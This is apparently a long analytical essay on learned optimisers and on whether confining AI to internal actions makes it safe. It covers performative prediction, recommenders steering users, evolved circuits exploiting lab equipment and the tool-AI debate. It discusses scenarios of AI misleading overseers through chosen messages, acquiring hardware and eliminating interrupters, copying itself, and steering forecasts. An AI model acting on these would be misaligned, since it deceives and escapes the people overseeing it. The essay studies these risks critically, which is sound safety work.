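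It would still be odd to count the planner and the Sokoban network as two agents. The planner is most of what makes the network an agent, since clearing the path channels more than halves the share of levels the network solves. There is also no sign of another part with different goals that uses the planner as a tool. If there is a second agent, it is the training run that produced the network, which can count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

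Conflict inside a network doesn't establish that it contains two agents. In the chess network Leela, look-ahead may point to a sacrifice while the late layers lead to a quiet move. But a person who calculates a sacrifice and then loses their nerve is still one player. The late layers' effect could come from a general preference for safe moves, which requires no separate planning.

The same search procedure can serve opposite goals. When a minimax program considers its opponent's reply, it searches for the move that is worst for itself. The program is using search to predict the opponent's play at that point, and nobody would say it contains a second agent that wants it to lose. Only the program's final choice of move shows which side it is playing for. Finding search in a network is therefore not enough to identify an agent inside it. Researchers also need to know what the search results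 control, and whether that part of the network keeps pursuing a goal when the rest would do something else. None of these experiments found a part like that.

### Verdict on the examples

| | Represents future states | Compares alternatives | Selects by an objective of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformer | no | no | only in the sense that it reduces the error on its examples |
| Leela without external search | yes, in difficult puzzles | some evidence | not shown |
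| Sokoban network | yes | yes | disputed |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymes | yes, a future word | weak evidence | not shown |

Training that uses only gradient steps can therefore produce a network that chooses between alternative plans, even though the update rule itself does not. The tiny drilling network gives no reason to expect this, since it only sorts points on a map. The regression transformer works much like the square-root loop, while the Sokoban network is closer to a route planner that also drives.

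## How internal optimisation affects the outside world

If a carpenter cuts a brace to the length printed by a program that computes the square root of 2, the program affects the shape of the frame, but it doesn't respond to how well the frame fits. Now suppose a workshop runs fifty copies of the program, each with a slightly different number in place of the 2, and keeps the copies whose braces fit best. If the saw cuts every brace a centimetre short, the copies it keeps will print about 1.424 metres instead of 1.414. Each copy still changes only its own estimate, but the workshop has selected the copies for how their estimates affect frames.

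Something can therefore have an effect without being selected for it. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental from directed influence, and count influence as directed only if the system passes their test by adapting when the consequences change.

### Route planners and traffic

In the earlier example, the back road took 31 minutes and the jammed motorway 37, so the planner showed the back road. Suppose every 100 drivers who switch add 2 minutes to the back road and take 1 minute off the motorway.

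| Drivers who switch | Back road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 min | 37 min |
| 100 | 33 min | 36 min |
| 200 | 35 min | 35 min |
| 500 | 41 min | 32 min |

A route planner's detour around a motorway jam saves time if 100 drivers take it, but if 500 do, they take longer than if they had all stayed in the jam. At its next update the planner will recommend the motorway, and the next 500 drivers will fill it up again. Each route it recommends is the quickest according to its data, but the data become wrong when drivers follow the recommendation.

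*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) tested this by simulating traffic in three cities of different sizes, using real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. At each level of adoption, the simulation randomly selected which vehicles followed the recommendations. In light traffic, the services reduced simulated carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as more drivers did. The paper describes earlier research on the question as fragmented and contradictory.

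Nobody selected these planners for the traffic they cause, but a planner can take that traffic into account. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a centralised method that chooses routes to relieve congestion. In the example above, such a planner could send 200 drivers to the back road and leave the rest on the motorway, so both roads take 35 minutes. Its computation is as internal as the ordinary planner's, but it compares recommendations by how they would affect traffic.

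### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with a bank run, in which people wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, and it fails because they withdraw their money.

The machine learning paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper's simplest mathematical case is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The following example uses the paper's formula with some numbers filled in.

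Suppose a website forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and people hurry to buy tickets when the forecast is high. If the forecast is f, the actual chance of selling out is

p = 0.575 + 0.25f

The website scores its forecasts by squared error, counting a sold-out concert as 1 and any other as 0. If a concert has probability p of selling out and the website forecasts f, the average error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term comes from chance and the second from the difference between the forecast and the true probability.

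| Forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| 100% | 82.5% | 0.175 |

If the website first forecasts 70%, then 75% of concerts sell out, and it changes its forecast to 75%. Then 76.25% sell out, and it changes the forecast again. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap, and the forecast settles at 76.7%, where it is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

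The forecast with the lowest error is 90%, which is ten points too high. Its error is low because publishing it makes more concerts sell out, and outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict. Retraining never reaches 90%, because each round only fits the outcomes that followed the previous forecast. Only a process that compared forecasts by their scores after publication could reach it. That process would select for the effect on ticket sales, whereas retraining affects sales without selecting for the effect.

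Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the error function is smooth and curved like a bowl, and if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. They also prove, under similar conditions, that the stable and best-scoring models are close to each other, and that how close depends on how strongly the model influences the data. If the concert forecast had a fifth as much influence on buyers, the two forecasts would be 71.1% and 72.2%.

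Honest forecasts are usually rewarded with a "proper scoring rule", such as squared error, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But this guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that without this assumption, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes, often by more than 5 to 10% in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to accurate. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits that may reveal whether an expert has misreported, and constructs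 rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in that model.

#### A forecast that decides who gets care

The concert website does little harm by exaggerating, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the best-scoring forecast causes deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

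| Forecast | Extra care | Patients who die | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 20% | no | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.13 |

Gradient descent would keep pushing the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecast of exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, has the lowest error but also leads to the highest death rate.

No forecast is stable here because a tiny change in the model, from 70% to just above 70%, changes the death rate by 70 percentage points. The usual proofs exclude such jumps. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier work on whether retraining converges assumed that the data change only gradually with the model.

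Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Suppose every forecast in the hospital is about 70%, with two in seven patients just above the threshold, who get the extra care, and the rest at or below it. Then the share who die is 2/7 × 20% + 5/7 × 90% = 70%. The forecasts are accurate on average, but only 20% of patients would have died if everyone had received the extra care.

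Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choosing the treatment with the lower risk may not solve this problem. A predictor could forecast 90% without care and 95% with it. The hospital would then withhold care, so nobody would ever test the false 95% forecast, and the 90% forecast would be accurate. This lowers the predictor's average error, which is 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 90% and 0.16 for an accurate forecast of 20%.

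Hudson's solution uses two predictors and scores each by how much it beats the other. An outcome that is easy to predict is easy for both, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards it. In a toy environment, training on this score made predictions more accurate and could eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned.

#### Where the steering could come from

A high score for steering doesn't by itself make a predictor steer, as the concert example shows. Hudson lists four ways in which it could happen:

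- The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score, because someone designed it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as economic competition.
- A model trained only on historical data carries its behaviour over to a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes.
- Developers produce a powerful model by a method that doesn't use gradients.

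To search over forecasts in this way without being designed to, a model would have to learn an optimiser whose objective covers what happens after the forecast. Researchers have looked for learned optimisers in chess and Sokoban networks, but none of those experiments found one with such an objective. The evidence about selection among models is more direct.

### When later data contain the effect

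A news site may judge its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions improve or because the readers become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning program will change its own future data to get a better score. They call an incentive "hidden" if changing the data would improve the score but the program doesn't learn to do it. A different training method may "reveal" the incentive, even though the program is scored in the same way.

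Such changes aren't always bad. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false, which is what drivers want. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar medical example, predicting an illness in order to prevent it. The concern is about programs that are supposed to predict people but end up changing them.

#### Two small tests

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. It is scored on squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step.

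Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. A program can therefore reduce its long-run error by making a prediction whose immediate error it could have reduced.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, because it follows the slope of the current error, which always pushes the second prediction back towards zero.

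The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. A program that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Without an outer layer, a standard policy-learning method almost always did.

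#### Adding an outer layer

They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The copies still learned only from the current error or reward. With large populations and short intervals, however, they often predicted more than 0.5 in the first test and cooperated in the second.

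One reason is that the outer layer covers a longer period. If it compares programs after ten steps, their scores partly reflect what they did in the first nine. But cooperation also appeared when the outer layer compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this by saying that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is probably receiving the benefit. Most cooperators get 0 and most defectors get −½, so an outer layer that keeps the higher scorers will tend to keep cooperators, even if it uses only one step's reward.

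They tested the two explanations separately. With a different outer layer, which maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, without an outer layer. Ten of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating, because the program's current and previous moves were usually the same and this distorted its estimates. That result required a special start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first state that rewarded it. Without this start, the program always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that the problem can arise without an outer layer, but not that it commonly does.

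Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program gives up half a point to cooperate, the next program to arrive gets the benefit. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer layer. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

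#### A simulated news site

The same researchers built a simple news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender learned to predict clicks, and in half of the trials an outer layer kept the most accurate of 20 copies.

The outer layer made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer layer caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but below 60% they caused less. Context swapping didn't help. The copies of the site developed different readerships, so a recommender that moved between them needed different behaviour in each.

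The researchers wrote the effects on readers into the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people. But it shows that selection can increase such changes even when nobody has altered the objective. A company adds a similar outer layer of selection if it tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, even if its engineers don't consider this training.

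### Circuits that used the laboratory

Besides people and data, physical equipment can connect a search to its surroundings. An evolutionary algorithm stores many candidate designs in memory, scores them, and makes new ones by altering and combining those that score well. If it scores the designs by running them on real equipment, anything that affects the equipment can affect the search.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a small corner of a reconfigurable chip. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, without the timers or counters an engineer would normally use. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how the circuit used loops that conventional design rules forbid and a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

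Bird and Layzell report an even odder case, in which Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kHz. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so he also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

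Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds of the test. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The search had produced a radio receiver, although nobody had asked for one and the design problem did not include radio waves.

Other circuits depended on different equipment in the room. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

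The radio received outside signals but sent none, so it isn't an example of a search taking control of its surroundings. It does show that the search involved more of its surroundings than its designers had in mind. Selection favoured whatever raised the measured score, so it would presumably also have kept an effect on the outside world if that had raised the score.

This depends on measuring the score in the physical world. Bird and Layzell point out that in a simulation, a design can use only the influences the experimenter has modelled. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. The square-root loop is like a simulation because it calculates its slope from a formula, so a radio wave could affect its answer only by corrupting the computer's memory. A search that timed several programs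 on a real machine and picked the fastest would be closer to Layzell's, because other activity on the machine could change the result.

### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

A recommender that optimises for real clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a design that uses predicted clicks instead. The recommender picks the content that would get the most clicks according to a model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions afterwards can't raise the predicted number of clicks, so the design seems to remove the incentive to influence people.

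Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. Suppose a site can start a visit with a calm article or an angry one. In its records, readers who began with the calm article clicked on two of the next ten articles, while those who began with the angry one clicked on four because it had made them want more angry articles. The site fits its user model to these records, so the recommender predicts more clicks if it starts with the angry article and shows that one.

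The recommender receives no real clicks and observes no change in anyone's opinions while it is choosing. But if angry articles put readers off instead, the records might contain one click rather than four. The site would then fit a different model, and the recommender would show the calm article. Its choice therefore depends on how recommendations change people, which is Kenton and colleagues' test for directed influence.

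A model built differently could avoid this. For instance, the site could ask readers which article they would prefer before they have seen either. The readers' answers and the recommendation would then stay the same even if the effect of angry articles changed.

Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the system is the same in both cases. It has an arrow from the recommendation to the user's later opinions, but none from those opinions to the predicted clicks. The missing connection runs through the data used to fit the model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that people can rely on such diagrams to find a system's incentives only if the rule for calculating the score doesn't depend on how people react.

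Their argument applies most clearly to the whole process of collecting data, fitting the model and recommending articles. Like a frozen policy, a recommender that is never refitted will go on showing angry articles after readers have grown tired of them. Its influence on readers still results from selection, but that selection happened when the site fitted the model to their past reactions.

### Verdict on the examples

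Judging how an internal procedure affects the outside world requires checking who uses its output, whether later feedback depends on that use, and whether anything selects among outputs based on their results.

| | Who or what uses the output | Does later feedback depend on it? | Does anything select for the outside effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root loop | a carpenter | no | only if the workshop keeps the copies whose braces fit |
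| Training run | an oil company | only if results from new wells join the training data | only if the company keeps the networks that find the most oil |
| Chess program during a game | the opponent | yes, through the next position | yes, its own search |
| Route planner | drivers | yes, with current traffic data | not unless it compares routes by their effect on traffic |
| Thermostat | a heater | yes, through the room's temperature | yes, but only when someone designs it |

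The chess program is the only one of the five that compares its possible outputs by what they would lead to in the outside world. The others can also have large effects, but if anyone selects for those effects, it is the people who design them or decide which version to keep.

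## Whether confining a system to internal actions makes it safe

A system that never acts directly on the outside world can cause harm only if someone or something uses its output. This is enough protection for the square-root loop, because a wrong number can at worst spoil a frame. It protects people much less from a system that plans better than they do, because they will want to follow its plans and may be unable to check them. Confinement also doesn't change what the system is searching for, which matters at least as much.

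### Displaying the answer instead of carrying it out

The best-known case for confinement is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an organisation that wanted to make advanced AI safe by giving it "Friendly" goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an extremely powerful AI of this kind, even after 100 of the best-qualified people had checked its goals. He preferred an AI that didn't pursue goals at all.

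Karnofsky describes software as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. Then an agent executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, which would let them replace execution with display. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead list its top answers with a score for each.

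He was proposing a tool, not a dangerous agent locked in a box. He saw no reason to expect the tool to trick anyone, because neither step has it maximise anything through what it displays. When a route planner shows a 31-minute back road and a 37-minute motorway, its calculation doesn't depend on which one the driver takes.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data, it can output suggestions for which data to collect and why, and people can decide. If it helps improve its own design, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Some people may build agents anyway to gain power quickly, but he thought this called for security measures against them.

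His two steps leave most internal actions unseen. A tool displays its final answer, but it runs every computation leading to that answer without anyone's approval. The square-root loop with Flint's step size changes its estimate more than a thousand times before it prints anything. So the proposal works only if the first step and the display of its result are both harmless, and critics have questioned both.

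### How a planner finds its plans

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) starts from Karnofsky's sketch of a short program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the best action. Yudkowsky points out that a practical planner can't check every action, so the plan it shows depends on its search method as well as its objective.

For harder problems, the search method itself has to be invented. Yudkowsky's example is Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. Researchers got these results by studying the structure of the problem and writing new programs, not by looking at a cube and planning as people naturally do. To outdo them, an AI would also have to do original research and write its own code, all within the "calculate"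 step.

Yudkowsky argues that Karnofsky's sketch leaves four difficult components unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts outcomes, how it selects plans without checking them all, and how it explains the result. An agent would need nearly the same components, so designers could get them wrong in most of the same ways even if they call the system a tool. Yudkowsky is often read instead as saying that the search is the source of the danger.

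### Scoring plans and scoring messages

Suppose a delivery company asks a program how to save time. Plan X saves 30 minutes a day but sends vans past a school at closing time, which the manager wouldn't accept. Plan Y saves 20 minutes and has no such drawback.

| What the program displays | What the manager does | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X, with the school | rejects it | 0 min |
| Plan Y | accepts it | 20 min |
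| Plan X, without the school | accepts it | 30 min |

One program scores *plans* by the time they would save if carried out, and it ranks X above Y. It then shows both plans to the manager in a fixed format. If that format includes schools, the manager picks Y. A second program scores *messages* by the time saved after the manager reads them, and it picks the message in the last row. Both programs only display text, but only the second program's scoring rewards misleading the manager.

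Karnofsky had the first program in mind, but Yudkowsky worries that it will become more like the second. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. Another program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no person can verify how the protein will fold. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, users will want the program to choose explanations they can understand, and to do that it must predict how people will react to what it displays.

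Yudkowsky repeats an example from one of Karnofsky's readers of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the disease is incurable and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. This can happen only if the program scores its answers by the effects of giving them, as with the hospital forecasts that affected who received care.

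A fixed format avoids this problem but can leave out something important. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program without the information that people value music may not list this effect, and listing every effect would make the list too long for anyone to read in full.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky then argued about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's best policy and printing it in readable form, without any code to execute it. Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts by combining a vast number of possible programs, which needn't describe the world in terms a person would recognise, and its plans are bare motor commands. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its developers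 gave it an interface people can follow.

That is true of Google Maps, but its developers chose in advance the concepts it calculates with, such as junctions and minutes. Nobody chose the concepts a neural network uses, and researchers needed probes and interventions to find a single future move in the chess network Leela. Yudkowsky's side of this exchange has therefore held up better.

Language models explain themselves in ordinary words, but developers train them partly on people's ratings. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong, which has been a serious obstacle in training GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training on ratings selects messages partly by their effect on the reader, so it favours more persuasive messages even if the finished model never compares two messages.

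### A search that plans its own search

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length, that the search for a solution can itself be dangerous. A programmer specifies only what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. Sophisticated software may begin by planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing power. It might then find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. If the software carries out that plan, the result could be catastrophic.

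A chess program that uses UCT controls its own search by choosing which game to simulate next. A second processor would probably help it more than any single simulation, but the program can't evaluate that option. It can only choose among simulated games, and nothing in its data represents the machine it runs on.

Bostrom's scenario therefore needs more than a powerful search. The options have to include actions such as acquiring hardware, and the software's model has to represent its own operation, so that it can predict that more hardware or fewer interruptions would lead to a better result. The software also needs a way to carry out the plan. A program that can only display text would show the plan to a reader, who might be alarmed by it, whereas one that gathers data over the internet during its search could start on the plan as soon as it found it.

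A commenter on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* wrote that a system that does extended research, generates new ideas and writes programs for its own experiments seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program, which searches by a fixed algorithm in a fixed, narrow representation of the world. Both work internally, so systems confined to internal actions can carry very different levels of risk.

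Bostrom concludes that if a tool needs powerful internal planning, it might be better to build an agent from the start, because programmers could then more easily see which criteria determine what it does. This is reasonable if the alternative is an agent that arises by accident, but it isn't an argument against tools whose search stays narrow.

### When the best plan is to remove the person

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool AI may recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without stating it, for example by copying the software into another system or arranging for people to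 always follow the AI's advice.

Suppose the delivery company makes 200 deliveries a day, and each waits four minutes for a dispatcher to approve the route, for a total of 800 minutes. Better routes would save two minutes per delivery, or 400 minutes. If a program scores plans by time saved, and its options include changes to how the company uses it, it will rank "let the program dispatch the vans" above every improvement to the routes.

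In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a critic said that a tool told to do one finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong replied, correctly, that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the program does, but not what the plan contains. The critic also compared the tool to Google Maps, which doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, but this shows only that a narrow search won't find plans that involve creating an agent.

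Armstrong also says that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, which goes too far. The delivery program ranks a plan first because it saves 800 minutes. It can do so openly, and the manager may refuse. Armstrong calls the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other systems. It is much more persuasive as a claim about what people will be advised to do than as a claim about tools' motives.

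#### Economic pressure

The manager may also accept for ordinary business reasons, which is the first of Gwern's two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The better a program gets, the more there is to gain by removing the person who approves its decisions. If a decision takes one second for the program and one for the person, improving the program alone can at most double the speed. Cutting the program's share to 0.01 seconds still leaves a total of 1.01 seconds, and removing the person as well makes the decision about a hundred times faster again.

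People who work with a program may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won.

Gwern adds that most users want results rather than advice; for example, they would rather be at their destination than know the best way to drive there. When YouTube switched from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations, the lead author called it the site's biggest launch improvement in two years. He said the new method could "lead the users toward a different state", so the commercial gain came from the kind of outside effect that tool AI is meant to avoid.

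Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without anyone's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. The large AI companies have since set out to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, lists 2025 announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google about agents, and attributes them to demand from users and investors.

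On this point, Gwern's prediction has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation that AI would mostly come as tools. But the argument is about what people will buy, and a safer product can sell worse. Companies can also automate some decisions and leave others to people, for instance by letting the program dispatch vans but not buy them.

### Whether agents are more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that a system becomes more intelligent by choosing its own computations and training data, in addition to any advantage it gains from acting. A tool "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". For example, recordings of a robot arm moving at random will probably contain no successful grips, so no amount of analysis will teach a program to grip. A program that can try its best guess and learn from the result will be able to grip much sooner.

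He also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can behave like any tool. Where other actions help, it can use them, and where they don't, it can refrain. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. In symbols, if the set of possible tools T is contained in the set of possible agents A, then

max over A ≥ max over T

This is mathematically correct, but a developer has to find a good agent, and the larger set is harder to search. Gwern accounts for this by assuming the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough future to benefit from exploring, but those assumptions can easily fail.

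Suppose a narrow program can choose between two methods, which succeed 55% and 50% of the time. A broader program can choose between these and 98 others, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the rest 50%. Each program has 100 trials. The narrow one tries each method 50 times and picks the one that did better. This is the 55% method about 69% of the time, so its picks succeed about 53% of the time on average. The broader one can try each method only once, and if it picks at random from those that worked, its success rate will be barely above 50%. It could do better by ignoring the 98 extra methods, but it would need some way to tell that this was the better choice.

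The proof is also only about performance on the objective. By the same reasoning, if every tool is also a possible agent, the most harmful agent is at least as harmful as the most harmful tool, so Karnofsky could accept the proof and still prefer tools.

Gwern defines a tool as an agent restricted to taking no actions "besides communication or random choice", which counts communication as an action. A program that picks the most effective message for the manager fits this definition, so being a tool in this sense is no evidence that a program is safe.

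#### Choosing a learning rate is not autonomy

Many of the choices on Gwern's list are small. A training program that picks the best of three learning rates does its job slightly better but is no closer to taking over a data centre. His evidence supports the claim that systems benefit from making choices, but a system can make thousands of choices from a small set of harmless options.

One of his own examples, AlphaGo, also supports the opposing view. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. To gain that extra intelligence it had to try moves and see what happened, but it could do this in simulation, without access to the real world, because the rules of Go are exact. Simulation works less well for a robot arm, because any model of friction will be slightly wrong, and worse still for a company that wants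 to know how customers will react.

Gwern would answer that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system gains by controlling more of them. He applies this to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. He says Google doubtless runs experiments on its users and keeps the versions that increase use. The software also gets feedback on how its routes change traffic, so he suggests that it may be a "secret agent". He offers no evidence about particular experiments. Even if he is right, the agent would be the company's whole process for selecting versions, and the calculation of one driver's route would remain narrow.

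### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler disagrees with the economic argument in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that narrow tools will prevail despite the benefits of agency. In his picture, powerful AI is a collection of services, each with limited resources and a limited task, such as translating documents or designing chips. AI research can also be automated this way, with separate systems that propose, train and test designs, so rapid progress doesn't require a single agent that rewrites itself.

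The argument relies on a distinction between the ability to learn and what a system has learned. A powerful learning system can produce a good translator that cannot learn new subjects and has no goals beyond the text it is given.

Bostrom had raised a difficulty for this kind of proposal. The useful tasks in a modern economy are so numerous and change so often that many would be out of date by the time programmers had written special software for each one. Software that can learn any new task would therefore have a great advantage. Drexler's automated research partly meets this objection because it could produce new services quickly, but a person or system would still have to decide which services to produce and how to combine them.

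That decision could also reintroduce an agent. If one service plans deliveries, another sends the vans out, and a third reports the results to the first, the three together sense, act and respond to feedback, so the company could have an agent without having bought one. Drexler's proposal is safer than a single general agent if people keep control of the connections, but companies face the same economic pressure to automate those connections as they do to remove the dispatcher.

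### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed recent proposal for a powerful system that isn't an agent. Its "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training rewards good explanations, whereas today's language models learn first to imitate human text and then to please people.

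A system can acquire agency through imitation even if nobody designed it to be an agent. Gwern admits that he considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

#### Whether inference steps are actions

Bengio and colleagues say that agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions a system can use to bring about outcomes in the world. By this definition an inference step is not such an action, because its direct effect is on the system's own computation. They count reasoning as part of intelligence.

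They also describe planning, reasoning and learning as optimisation problems. A Scientist AI could therefore do a great deal of optimisation, and might even choose which computations to run next, without having much agency in their sense. A metareasoner's choice of computation can still be called a decision, because the two accounts mean different things by "action". Only affordances concern what a system can do to its surroundings.

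Bengio and colleagues' example of a person with zero affordances is someone with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. But most people with the condition can move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. A narrow channel is enough to have a large effect if someone is paying attention to it. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about AI in a sealed computer environment, which still has some affordances through its human operators.

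#### Keeping predictions from steering

They restrict what the system optimises for as well as confining it to internal actions. They fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, which removes the reward for changing the world to make it easier to predict. As a further precaution, the system can answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

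In the earlier concert example, publishing a higher forecast made more people buy tickets. Suppose a concert has a 70% chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast. A Scientist AI would answer 70%, and once the website published that, the actual chance would rise to 75%. The forecast would be five points too low, but nothing in the objective favours exaggerating it to 90%. For most purposes, removing the incentive to exaggerate is worth that loss of accuracy. Someone who needs to know what will happen after publication has to ask a different question, which may bring back the incentive to steer the outcome.

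Bengio and colleagues also respond to Gwern's claim that tools learn poorly because they can't choose their data. They argue that a system can use its probabilities to design informative experiments, and people can then decide whether to run them. This is a more detailed version of Karnofsky's answer, and it has the same drawback of delay.

#### How a Scientist AI could become part of an agent

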